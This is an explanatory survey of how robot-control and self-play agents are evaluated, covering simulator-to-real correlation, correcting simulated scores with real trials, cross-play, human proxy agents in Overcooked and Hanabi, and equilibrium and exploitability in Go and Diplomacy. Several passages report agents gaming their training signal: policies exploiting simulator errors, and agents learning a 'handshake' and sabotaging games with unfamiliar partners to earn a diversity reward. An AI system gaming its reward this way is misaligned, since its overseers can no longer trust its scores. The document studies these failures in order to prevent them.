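A team that relied on VLA-Arena would collect more training data with varied layouts, even though unfamiliar objects did more harm on the real robot than varied layouts did. REALM ranks the four changes correctly but overstates the effect of wording. The smaller differences are uncertain because each combination of policy, task and change had only five real runs.

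### Why two studies disagree about PolaRiS

Ranawaka and colleagues rebuilt their seven tasks in PolaRiS and ran the same policies there. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged about 0.31, far below the 0.9 that Jain and colleagues reported. This average covers six tasks, because every policy scored zero on the seventh in PolaRiS, which left its correlation undefined.

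Much of the difference probably comes from fine-tuning. Before testing a policy in PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues fine-tune it for 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real data and 10% simulated demonstrations, to adapt it to simulated images. The roughly 350 simulated demonstrations come from 15 other scenes with other objects, so they do not teach the test tasks. Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to test existing policies unmodified.

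The two studies therefore agree more than it appears from their headline numbers. Jain and colleagues also found that without fine-tuning the correlation was too low to rank policies accurately. Ranawaka and colleagues tried one policy with this fine-tuning, a version of π0.5 released with PolaRiS, and it succeeded more often in their scenes than the original. They excluded it from the comparison, and one policy could not have shown whether fine-tuning improves the correlation. A direct test would be to fine-tune all the policies in this way and rerun them on the same seven tasks. Having Jain and colleagues build the scenes would also help, since Ranawaka and colleagues built their own and had to make adjustments, such as adding an invisible flat surface for objects to rest on.

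The relevant figure depends on whether a team can retrain the policy. A team that cannot, perhaps because another company owns the policy, needs to know how well the simulator predicts real scores for unmodified policies. Retraining produces a slightly altered copy, and the simulated score is for that copy, so a team that retrains should check that the copy performs like the original on the real robot.

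Too much fine-tuning makes the agreement worse again. Jain and colleagues repeated the process five times, for up to 10,000 steps each. A few hundred steps helped, and 1,000 consistently gave a strong correlation, but much longer training reduced it.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports a similar pattern in REALM, using demonstrations of the test tasks. Fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and cut the average error in the sensitivities from 0.110 to 0.041. With 20 demonstrations, the ranking was still reasonable, but the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and so reacted less to changes such as new wording. A correlation measured after a certain amount of training in a simulator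 may therefore not hold for policies that have had more.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A team that needs an actual success rate for one policy can use SureSim, the method that Badithela and colleagues propose.

1. Draw a large number of cases at random from the conditions of interest.
2. Run the policy on all of them in simulation.
3. Pick a few of the cases at random and run those on the real robot as well.
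4. In these paired cases, subtract each simulated score from the real one and average the differences.
5. Add this correction to the average simulated score.

With n paired cases and N others, the estimate is:

estimated real score = average of S over all n + N cases + average of (R − S) over the n paired cases

In one experiment, researchers trained a policy on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, then tested it on other objects. Each trial scored between 0 for no grasp and 1 for full success. Over 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. The average simulated score over these objects and 700 others was about 0.175. Adding the difference as a correction gives an estimate of 0.233 for the average real score.

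The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is. Because the paired cases are a random sample of all the cases, the simulated scores added in one term and subtracted in the other cancel on average, leaving the real score. Badithela and colleagues combine the estimate with a method for calculating confidence intervals that works for any number of trials. A 90% interval then contains the true average at least 90% of the time, even with a poor simulator, although a poor simulator makes the interval wider.

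#### How much real testing it saves

For the tomato policy, SureSim's 90% interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 using the 60 real results alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an equally narrow interval from real trials alone. For a version of π0 that could handle more objects, it needed over 20% fewer.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which cases this particular policy will fail. This is a different question from whether it ranks policies correctly, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on the other. When simulated trials are plentiful, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, whose variance depends on:

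variance of (R − S) = variance of R + variance of S − 2 × covariance of R and S

For a large sample, simulation helps only if the variance of R − S, the difference between the real and simulated scores, is smaller than the variance of R. This requires the correlation between R and S to be greater than half the standard deviation of S divided by the standard deviation of R. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to be above 0.5.

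Badithela and colleagues also found a case where SureSim did not help. They tested π0 from three easy starting positions, where its average real score was 0.98, so there were few failures for the simulator to predict. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05, and the variance of R − S was 0.029, about twice the real scores' variance of 0.014. When they included a harder fourth position, the correlation rose to 0.59 and SureSim became useful again.

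Running more simulations narrows the interval only up to a point. In a test with up to 50,000 simulated trials, it stopped narrowing after about 5,000 because the 60 paired trials limited how precisely the correction could be estimated.

The guarantee also assumes that the paired cases and the extra simulated ones come from the same mix of conditions. In these experiments, the extra objects came from a separate library of 3D models. The researchers removed models unlike any of their 120 real objects, but the match was only approximate.

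### Whether the correlation survives optimisation

Suppose a team finds a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real scores among policies that learned from real demonstrations, and then decides to train new policies in the simulator. The correlation does not show that the new policies' simulated scores can be trusted, because the original policies had no chance to learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

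Ranawaka and colleagues provide the data for a small test. Their comparison on three of the tasks used three policies fine-tuned on real demonstrations. They also trained versions of π0 and π0.5 on simulated demonstrations and ran these in both environments. Recalculating the measures with these two policies added gives:

| Task | Pearson correlation, real-trained only | With simulator-trained added | Rank violation, real-trained only | With simulator-trained added |
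|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Put marker in drawer | 0.92 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Throw away rubbish | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

On the drawer task, two versions of π0.5 each succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, but one succeeded in 20% of real runs and the other in 92%. The first was trained on simulated data, and the second on both simulated and real data. A third version, trained on real data, succeeded in 20% of simulated runs and 60% of real ones.

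This is good evidence that a correlation can fail to carry over to policies trained in the simulator, but weaker evidence that the policies exploited the simulator's errors. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by maximising the simulated score, although the researchers used simulated scores to pick the best saved version of each. A simpler explanation is that each policy did better with the kind of images it had trained on. Reinforcement learning would optimise the simulated score much more strongly and could produce larger errors. The sets of policies are very small, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact correlations.

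In another task from the same study, simulated success did not predict real success. A two-armed robot trained to throw away rubbish, using simulated demonstrations with a copy of the real objects, succeeded in 97% of simulated runs and none of the real ones. Ranawaka and colleagues then added one, three or nine alternative versions of the objects to the training data. Simulated success stayed at 97% or 98%, while real success was 9%, 45% and 28% respectively. Tests on simulated objects that the policy had never seen did not reveal the problem either, with success rates between 94% and 100%. Simulated scores were much more accurate when the same robot put a pot on a stove, where a policy trained on the copied objects alone succeeded in 85% of simulated runs and 91% of real ones.

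Some uses of a simulator seem less likely to weaken the correlation between simulated and real scores. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) used a simple, fast simulator during development to check saved versions of their policies and find failures. Their final policy for picking up objects succeeded in 79.9% of simulated attempts and 79.0% of attempts on a real Franka arm. π0.5, which they had not developed with this simulator, succeeded in 20.9% of attempts in simulation and 25.0% on the real arm. Cui and colleagues' policy learned its movements from human demonstrations in the real world, and they used the simulator to choose and improve versions of it. This gives a policy far less opportunity to fit the simulator's errors than millions of steps of training in simulation would.

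### Repeating the test as training proceeds

A team that plans to optimise in a simulator should include in its first paired comparison some policies optimised in that simulator by the same method. If it has none, it can train a few small ones. It should then save versions of the main policy at intervals during training and run each on the same matched cases in both environments.

Suppose the delivery robot produces these results, which are invented:

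| Saved version | Simulated parcels per day | Real parcels per day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 2 | 75 | 68 | 7 |
| 3 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| 4 | 92 | 61 | 31 |

Over the first three versions, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.96. An engineer who looked only at the correlation would continue training and lose nine real parcels a day. The difference between the scores is an earlier warning sign, because it doubles between the second and third versions, while real performance is still rising slightly. Real performance then falls, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found when they optimised language models against a reward model.

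SureSim can reduce the number of real trials these checks need, and it does not depend on a correlation measured on other policies. Its confidence interval is valid for an optimised policy as long as the real trials use that version of the policy. If the policy has learned to exploit the simulator, the paired trials will tend to show real scores below the simulated ones, and the correction will lower the estimate. But exploitation can also weaken the correlation between real and simulated trials, so SureSim may save fewer real trials for such a policy.

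Checking many versions increases the chance of a mistake. If the team computes ten 90% intervals, on average one may miss the true score, so the team should use a higher confidence level, such as 99%. If it uses the real results to pick the best version, it also needs to run new real trials of that version.

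## Preparing a self-play agent for human partners

A self-play score measures how well an agent cooperates with copies of itself. An agent can get a perfect score and still work badly with most people.

Suppose an agent and a person meet in a narrow corridor. They get past each other if both step to their own left or both step to their own right, and otherwise they collide. Each choice of side is a convention, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. An agent that practises with a copy of itself will settle on one side and score 1.0 in self-play either way. If it has learned to step left and 30% of people step left, it will score 0.3 with people.

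More self-play would not help. A copy that tried stepping right would collide with the other copy. Self-play provides no evidence about which side people prefer and gives the agent no reason to learn to adapt. If the agent met each person ten times and copied their last move, it would get past the left-steppers ten times and the right-steppers nine times, for a score of 0.93. This assumes that people stick to one side. If the person also switched after every collision, the two would keep colliding.

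The other player's mistakes usually help the agent in a competitive game but hurt both players in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the agent chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner also plays well. The partner plays badly, and both get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

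### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which has since become the standard test in this field. Two cooks share a small kitchen and have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

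The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and trained a model on each half to predict a player's next move. One model became a training partner, and the other, called the human proxy agent, stood in for a person during testing.

Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy agent. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy agent was a weaker player than a copy. But an agent trained with the first human model did much better with the proxy agent, even though that model was crude and sometimes got stuck walking into its partner. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one. They stood waiting for soup from that pot while their partner filled the other.

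The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model beat the self-play methods in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, but smaller than when the proxy agent was the partner.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the difference by adapting. In the smallest kitchen, for example, self-play agents kept trying to take one route to the delivery counter even when someone was standing in the way. People could work this out and move aside, but the proxy agent could not. Testing with the proxy agent therefore made self-play agents look worse than they were with people.

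### Diagnosing a failed robot handover

A low score with unfamiliar partners does not show which of the agent's expectations was wrong. Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) identified the wrong expectation in *When Will You Hand It Over?* by changing one property of the partner at a time.

In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learns to take a half-kilogram parcel from a giver's hand controlled by a second policy. The two policies learn together with largely the same reward. A handover succeeds only if the robot holds the parcel alone for half a second, without dropping it on the way, letting it slip more than 3 centimetres or pressing hard on the giver's hand.

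In two training runs, the robot succeeded in 95% and 90% of handovers with its own partner. With unfamiliar scripted partners, it succeeded in 31% in both runs. The researchers then altered the partners without retraining the robot and ran each version on the same 200 scenarios. A repeat of the baseline gave 87% for the second run.

| Partner | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Own partner, unchanged | 95.0% | 87.0% |
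| Own partner, no fine corrections of position | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Own partner, no corrections of tilt | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Own partner, constant reaching speed | 93.5% | 81.5% |
| Own partner, starts one second late | 6.0% | 33.5% |
| Scripted partner, unchanged | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Scripted partner, earliest start | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| Scripted partner, earliest start, fastest reach, no hesitation or sway | 80.0% | 65.0% |
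| Scripted partner, latest start | 27.0% | 19.5% |

The robot depended on when its partner started. Any delay reduced the partner's reward, so during training the partner always began at once, and the robot learned to take the parcel at a fixed moment while it was still moving. The robot did not depend on the partner's small corrections, since removing them made almost no difference.

The problem was already present when the robot first touched the parcel. When its partner was on time, the robot touched the parcel 9 centimetres from the handover point with its hand open, and got a stable grasp 99% of the time. When the partner was late, it touched the parcel 30 centimetres from that point with its hand already 42% closed, and got a stable grasp 13% of the time.

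The diagnosis is stronger because the tests run in both directions, with a late start breaking a partnership that worked and an early start improving one that did not. But the early start closed only 42% of the gap between scripted and own partners in the first run and 36% in the second. Also speeding up the reach and removing hesitation and sway raised these figures to 77% and 61%. Timing was the largest single cause found, but other differences mattered too.

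#### The repair

The researchers then trained the robot further while holding the partner still for a random time of up to one second at the start of each handover. The robot could not observe the delay in advance. This applies domain randomisation to the partner's timing instead of to friction or mass.

After 300 more updates, success with the unfamiliar scripted partners rose to about 80% in both runs. With the same amount of extra training but no delays, success was only 35% and 41%, so the delays caused most of the improvement. The robot did not get worse with partners that started promptly. It also improved with partners that started later than any in training, from 24% to 77% in one run and from 11% to 56% in the other.

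Training with past versions of the partner, a more common precaution, had already failed. Half the original training episodes could use one of up to eight past versions, but all of these had learned to start immediately, so the robot had trained with only one kind of timing.

Every version of the robot succeeded less than 5% of the time with one type of partner, which withdrew for good if the parcel moved more than 3 centimetres before it let go. No people took part. The researchers designed the scripted partners themselves, and the partners' start times largely overlapped the training delays. The 80% result is therefore evidence about partners that start late, and people may differ from the training partner in ways that nobody has yet scripted.

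### How to read a cross-play table

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners that trained separately. Researchers often train several agents with the same method, starting from different random numbers, and put every pairing in a table. For three agents in the corridor, two of which step left, the table would be:

| | Agent 1 (left) | Agent 2 (left) | Agent 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
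| Agent 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| People | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. Here self-play averages 1.0 and cross-play averages 0.33, which is good evidence that training produces incompatible conventions.

A high cross-play score is harder to interpret. If agent 3 had also learned to step left, every cross-play score would be 1.0, but all three agents would still score 0.3 with people. In general, if a share q of training runs learns to step left, the average cross-play score is q² + (1 − q)². This average rises from 0.5 to 1.0 as the runs become more consistent, whichever side people prefer. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues warn about this problem in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) and also pair agents trained by different methods.

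In one real case, the handover robot succeeded 96% and 80% of the time with the partner from the other training run, because both partners started at once. A developer who ran only that test would have overestimated the robot's success with the scripted partners about threefold.

A low score can also mean that the partner is bad at the task. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) split the controls of a simulated lunar lander between two players, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained agents with four types of partner, then tested each agent with new partners of all four types.

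| Partners in training | Score with new partners of the same type | Score with the other three types |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with human-like delays | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| An evolving population | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Self-play agents and their past versions | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner that learns alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The agent in the first row trained with delayed partners, which were the hardest for every agent, so it had the most to gain from a change of partner. It is the only agent that does better with unfamiliar types, but this may not mean that it generalises best. A fair comparison gives two agents the same partners, of types that neither trained with. On that comparison, the first agent scored 4.5 points below the second and 4.0 above the third, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores within a column, where the partners are identical, are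 therefore a better first comparison than changes along a row.

### Training with varied partners

An agent can avoid depending on a single convention by training with many partners. Fictitious co-play, a widely used method from 2021, trains several self-play agents separately and keeps early versions of each as less skilled partners. It then trains a final agent with both the fully trained agents and their early versions.

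Training an agent with varied partners helps only if the partners differ in ways that affect coordination. Many methods reward partners for choosing different actions in the same situation. Sarkar and colleagues point out that two cooks can take different routes around a kitchen and still divide the work identically, so either could work with the other's partner. They propose measuring diversity by cross-play, in which a new partner adds diversity only if it works badly with the existing ones.

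Rewarding low cross-play scores creates another proxy problem, because an agent can get a low score by sabotaging the game whenever it detects an unfamiliar partner. For example, it might put a plate in a strange place at the start and cooperate only if its partner picks the plate up. The two agents would then look as if they followed different conventions even if they cooked the same way.

Sarkar and colleagues call this signal a handshake. To prevent it, they start some games from situations the agent reached while playing with a random mix of its usual partner and unfamiliar ones. They then reward the agent for playing well with its usual partner for the rest of the game, so a missing handshake no longer means that sabotage will earn a reward. In Overcooked, an agent trained on the resulting conventions scored higher with people than agents trained by plain self-play or by a method that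 rewards agents for acting differently from one another.

### Training in varied environments

Jha and colleagues kept self-play but changed the kitchen in every game. A habit that works in one kitchen, such as always walking clockwise, may be useless in the next, so they expected agents to learn more general rules. They built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens that two cooks can solve, and left the five standard kitchens out of training.

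In a test with 80 people on two of the standard kitchens, the agent scored higher than one trained by fictitious co-play, even though only the fictitious co-play agent had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, the best method at the time for a single kitchen, but participants rated it a better partner than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general habit of keeping out of the way, which can lower the score when the person plays badly.

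Varying the training environment does not always remove conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a task in which two agents must stand on the same one of two goal squares. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions coped with new positions, but their scores fell with new partners. Evidently, the agents still needed a convention for choosing between the squares, even when the positions varied.

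Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a set of self-play agents across many kitchens, kept early and late versions of each, and used these as partners to train a final agent in equally varied kitchens. The final agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires it to anticipate the partner's next move to some extent.

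In the study, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in random order, in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, including one trained with only varied kitchens and three trained with varied partners in a single kitchen. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

This is the strongest evidence from tests with people for any of these methods, but the comparison left out E3T, which had outscored the varied-kitchen agent in the earlier study. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of varied partners, because the new agent differed from the varied-kitchen agent in its prediction task as well. Removing that task clearly lowered cross-play scores, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that version with people.

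Their results also give a reason to doubt simple measures of diversity. Averaged over five kitchens, their partners varied less in which actions they chose than the partners in the three competing partner-based methods, but the final agent still did best with people.

### Partners with human delays and errors

Simmons and colleagues instead varied their training partners by giving them human physical limits. Each partner sees the lander 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, needs another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then must wait before its next action. It also misses small changes in speed and angle. The partners learn to fly as well as they can under these limits, so nobody has to record people or invent preferences for the partners.

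To check whether the partners play like people, the researchers compared their solo flights with those of 20 volunteers on 22 measures, such as how long each key press lasts. The delays made play more human, but a large gap remained. Partners with delays were a distance of 4.12 from the human group, compared with 7.41 for agents without delays and 1.19 between two random halves of the human group. Partners with delays also matched people poorly on some measures. For example, they touched no controls 31% of the time, while people and agents without delays both did so 45% of the time.

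The agents trained with these partners matched those from the two population methods in cross-play, but no one has yet tested them with people. The approach may plausibly add variety, but it has not yet shown an advantage. The handover study gives some reason to expect an advantage where timing matters, since a single delay helped more in that study than a pool of past partners.

### Training with models of human play

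Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or number and try to play cards in the right order for up to 25 points. After three wrong cards, the game ends with a score of 0. Since hints are limited, experienced players agree on extra meanings for them, and agents trained together invent their own. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for which the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the newest card was safe to play, a meaning no person would guess.

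Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built human proxy agents for Hanabi from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on a public website. They first trained models to imitate the recorded moves. These models failed in situations unlike those in the recorded games, and they scored zero in at least 66% of three-player games with copies of themselves. The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, penalizing departures from the imitated play, and the share of zero scores fell below 1%.

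The proxy agents were compared with recorded games to check that they still played like humans. The two-player agents chose the same move as the person 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitation models did. They gave hints about as often as people did and worked well with the imitation models in most games.

The challenge gives entrants only 1,858 of the two-player games, then scores their agents over 1,000 games with the proxy agents. Some of the first results were:

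| Method | Human games used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 0 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Training with an imitation model | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0 | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 0 | 13.91 | 19 |
| Plain self-play | 0 | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

Proxy agents paired with each other averaged 22.76. Plain self-play scored well below that. Fictitious co-play, which used 144 saved partners here, made up less than a third of the difference.

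Other-play stops agents from choosing arbitrarily between strategies that differ only in labels, such as which colour has a special meaning. Its median score is 5 points above its mean, which indicates that many games went well and others went very badly, a split that the mean alone would not show.

The best method, off-belief learning, used no human data. It begins with an agent that interprets each past move as if the partner had chosen it at random, so a hint means little more than its literal content. The next agent interprets moves as if the first agent had made them, and so on for several levels. Each level builds on a fixed starting point, which makes the agents less likely to develop private codes.

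Human data is still valuable when there is enough of it. With the full set of recorded games, training with an imitation model reached 22.59 instead of 19.41. The 22.59 is somewhat inflated, because the proxy agents used for the test came from the same recordings.

### What people read into a hint

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how far Hanabi players go beyond the literal content of hints. For each card played, the paper calculates the chance that it would fail, given only the hints' literal content and the cards the player could see. If these leave four equally likely identities and only one is playable, the chance of failure is 75%. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate.

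| Players | Calculated failure rate | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AIs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People playing together often played cards that looked risky, and these plays usually succeeded. If they had always played the card with the lowest calculated risk, they would have failed 15.6% of the time instead of 5.3%. The rule-based AIs were certain to succeed on 82% of their plays, so games between them give little evidence about whether a person could understand their hints.

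How often people's plays failed depended heavily on their AI partner. Two of the three AIs in the study chose hints to prompt particular actions, and people paired with them failed on 14% and 18% of plays. The third just gave informative hints, and people paired with it failed on 34%, although the cards they played were calculated to be about as risky. The difference also appeared when the same person played with different AIs.

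People may also have read unintended meanings into the AI's moves. When people with an AI partner played a card that no hint had pointed to, the play failed 84% of the time, compared with the 72% expected from the literal information alone. In human pairs, such plays failed only 22% of the time, compared with an expected 69%.

Fukushima and colleagues recommend reporting the gap for games with people, alongside the score. They prove that, with a fair shuffle and no outside information, a nonzero gap means the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. The gap does not show how much information the choices carried or whether the players cooperated well. Fifth-level off-belief agents had a gap of +21.7 when playing with copies of themselves, so a large gap between AIs does not show that they use human conventions. Two participants made 53% of the plays behind the figures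 for people with AIs, though leaving them out hardly changed the differences between partners.

### When the person wants something else

All the methods so far assume the person is trying to maximise the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when that assumption is false.

In one simulated kitchen, players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner produced by fictitious co-play learned to make onion soup because it earns points faster. The final agent therefore never trained with a partner that made tomato soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot and ruined it.

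Yu and colleagues gave each training partner its own hidden reward, with random weights on events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. They removed partners that behaved alike, added some ordinary ones, and trained the final agent to maximise the game's score with all of them. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, this agent averaged 277.9 points, while three methods without hidden rewards averaged between 15.6 and 23.3.

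Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, first freely and then trying to score as high as possible. After free play, they preferred the new agent. In the tomato kitchen, it put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled tomato pot 0.21 times per game on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. It was also the only agent that ever helped by adding a tomato. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the others.

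The method has two limits. First, designers must list the events that people might care about, and a preference outside the list will not appear in training. Second, the final agent still maximises the game's score. It helps with tomatoes because tomato soup earns points, but it would earn nothing for helping a person who wanted a tidy kitchen. The game's score is then a poor proxy for what the person wants, and training with more varied partners cannot correct that.

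### Why a human proxy agent is still a proxy

Human proxy agents are cheap to test with, and researchers can repeat a test exactly. They can also run thousands of games, whereas in a study with people they may get only a few from each participant. But a high score with a proxy supports a claim about people only to the extent that the proxy resembles them.

Yu and colleagues found that the Overcooked models from 2019 covered only a narrow part of how people play. In their own results, an evaluator who relied on the proxy agent would have misjudged two comparisons between their agent and its rivals. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, their agent and the best rival scored about the same with the proxy agent, at 107 and 110 points averaged over the two positions, but their agent was significantly better with people. In another kitchen, their agent led with the proxy agent but was only comparable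 to its rivals when playing with people.

The Hanabi proxy agents were trained on far more data, but all of it comes from players on one website who follow a published set of conventions. A beginner, or a family with its own habits, may play quite differently. Dizdarević and colleagues describe direct play with people as the ultimate validation of their agents, but they have not yet done it.

A proxy agent's errors matter more when another agent trains against it. An imitation model is unreliable in situations its recordings do not cover, and Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit this, much as it exploits a simulator's faulty physics. They suggest periodically recording people with the current agent and retraining the human model on those games. The Hanabi challenge protects its test by keeping the proxy agents private and allowing each registered entrant a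 single run.

Nobody yet knows how well cross-play or proxy agents generally predict an agent's ranking with people. Simmons and colleagues plan to test this by having 100 people play with all four of their agent types. Three of these types have average cross-play scores between 244 and 252, too close for their order to mean much. The fourth, which trained with a single partner that learned alongside it, averaged 228. The clearest prediction the study can test is therefore that this type will also come last with people.

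## Judging a self-play agent against human opponents

Self-play has stronger theoretical support in competitive games than in cooperative ones, because agents in cooperative games can settle on conventions that people do not share. The support is strongest for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. However, this support applies only if the agent has reached an equilibrium, and a high win rate does not show that it has.

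### What an equilibrium guarantees

A *best response* is a policy that maximizes a player's reward against given opponents. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Nash equilibrium* as a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others.

In a two-player zero-sum game, write V(A, B) for the first player's average payoff when that player uses policy A and the opponent uses B. Suppose A* and B* form an equilibrium. Because B* is a best response, no other policy can push the first player's payoff any lower:

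V(A*, B) ≥ V(A*, B*) for every B

The right-hand side is the *value* of the game. If the game favours neither side, the value is zero, so a player using A* will not lose on average to anyone, including people unlike any opponent it met in training.

Say a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores 0. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. These add up to zero, so a player who chooses each option a third of the time averages zero whatever the opponent does. This player still averages zero against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit could win every game by playing paper.

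Self-play may never reach the equilibrium if an agent trains only against its latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, if the agent starts with rock, the next version learns paper, the one after that learns scissors, and then rock returns. Every version beats the one before it and loses to the one before that. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see a 100% win rate every time and no sign of the cycle. The agent plays each option equally often over a full cycle, so the average of its versions is the equilibrium even though no single version is. Many algorithms with convergence proofs use such an average.

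### Why win rate does not measure distance from equilibrium

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define *exploitability* as how much a best response earns above the value of the game. For a policy A in a game with value v:

exploitability of A = v − (minimum over B of V(A, B))

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player has an exploitability of 0, while a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. Suppose both play against a crowd that chooses scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. The rock player averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per game and the equilibrium player averages 0, so ranking them by these results would put the more exploitable player first.

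Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers instead freeze the agent and train an *exploiter* to beat it. The exploiter's winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a best response would win at least as much.

### Why the guarantee fails with more players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy protects a player only if all the others play their part of the same equilibrium. Suppose three players each choose left or right, and anyone who chooses differently from the other two gives each of them 1 point. Everyone choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing right, because in either case a player who switched alone would lose 2 points. An agent that learned to choose left in self-play would lose 2 points in every game against two people who choose right, even though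 the game is zero-sum and the agent plays its part in an equilibrium perfectly.

Shared interests cause the same problem with only two players, as when two people meet in a corridor. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computing power would not solve it. Self-play can still do well without the guarantee, as it has in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial.

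### One algorithm in two versions of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Players can order their units to support another player's attack, so they need to cooperate even though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through moves. A two-player version, France against Austria, keeps the map and the rules but removes the need for allies.

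The 2021 study used both versions to test DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human games. In the two-player version, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall score was 78%.

Yet an agent trained to beat DORA, starting from DORA's own networks, won 90.5% of games against it. This exploiter still won 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play. An exploiter trained by a simpler method, without access to DORA's networks, won only 77.0%, so a tester who tried only that method would have underestimated DORA's weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues note that exploiting a fixed agent is much easier than being hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't need to keep its own play unpredictable.

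The results were very different in the seven-player game, where an average player scores one-seventh, or 14.3%. DipNet imitates human games, while SearchBot uses networks trained on human games and also searches for better moves.

| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
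| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |

Against DipNets, DORA scored above average, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much as DORA. Against SearchBots, DORA scored slightly below average. When six copies of DORA played one SearchBot, they beat it decisively. A developer who ran only that last test would have thought DORA was much the stronger agent, but a person playing online will not usually face six copies of DORA.

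The final row suggests that separate training runs reached different equilibria. An order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attack, so an agent used to one way of dividing attack and support orders will fail among players who divide them another way. DORA's strength in the two-player game is therefore weak evidence of its strength among people in the full game, even though the rules, the map and the learning algorithm are nearly the same.

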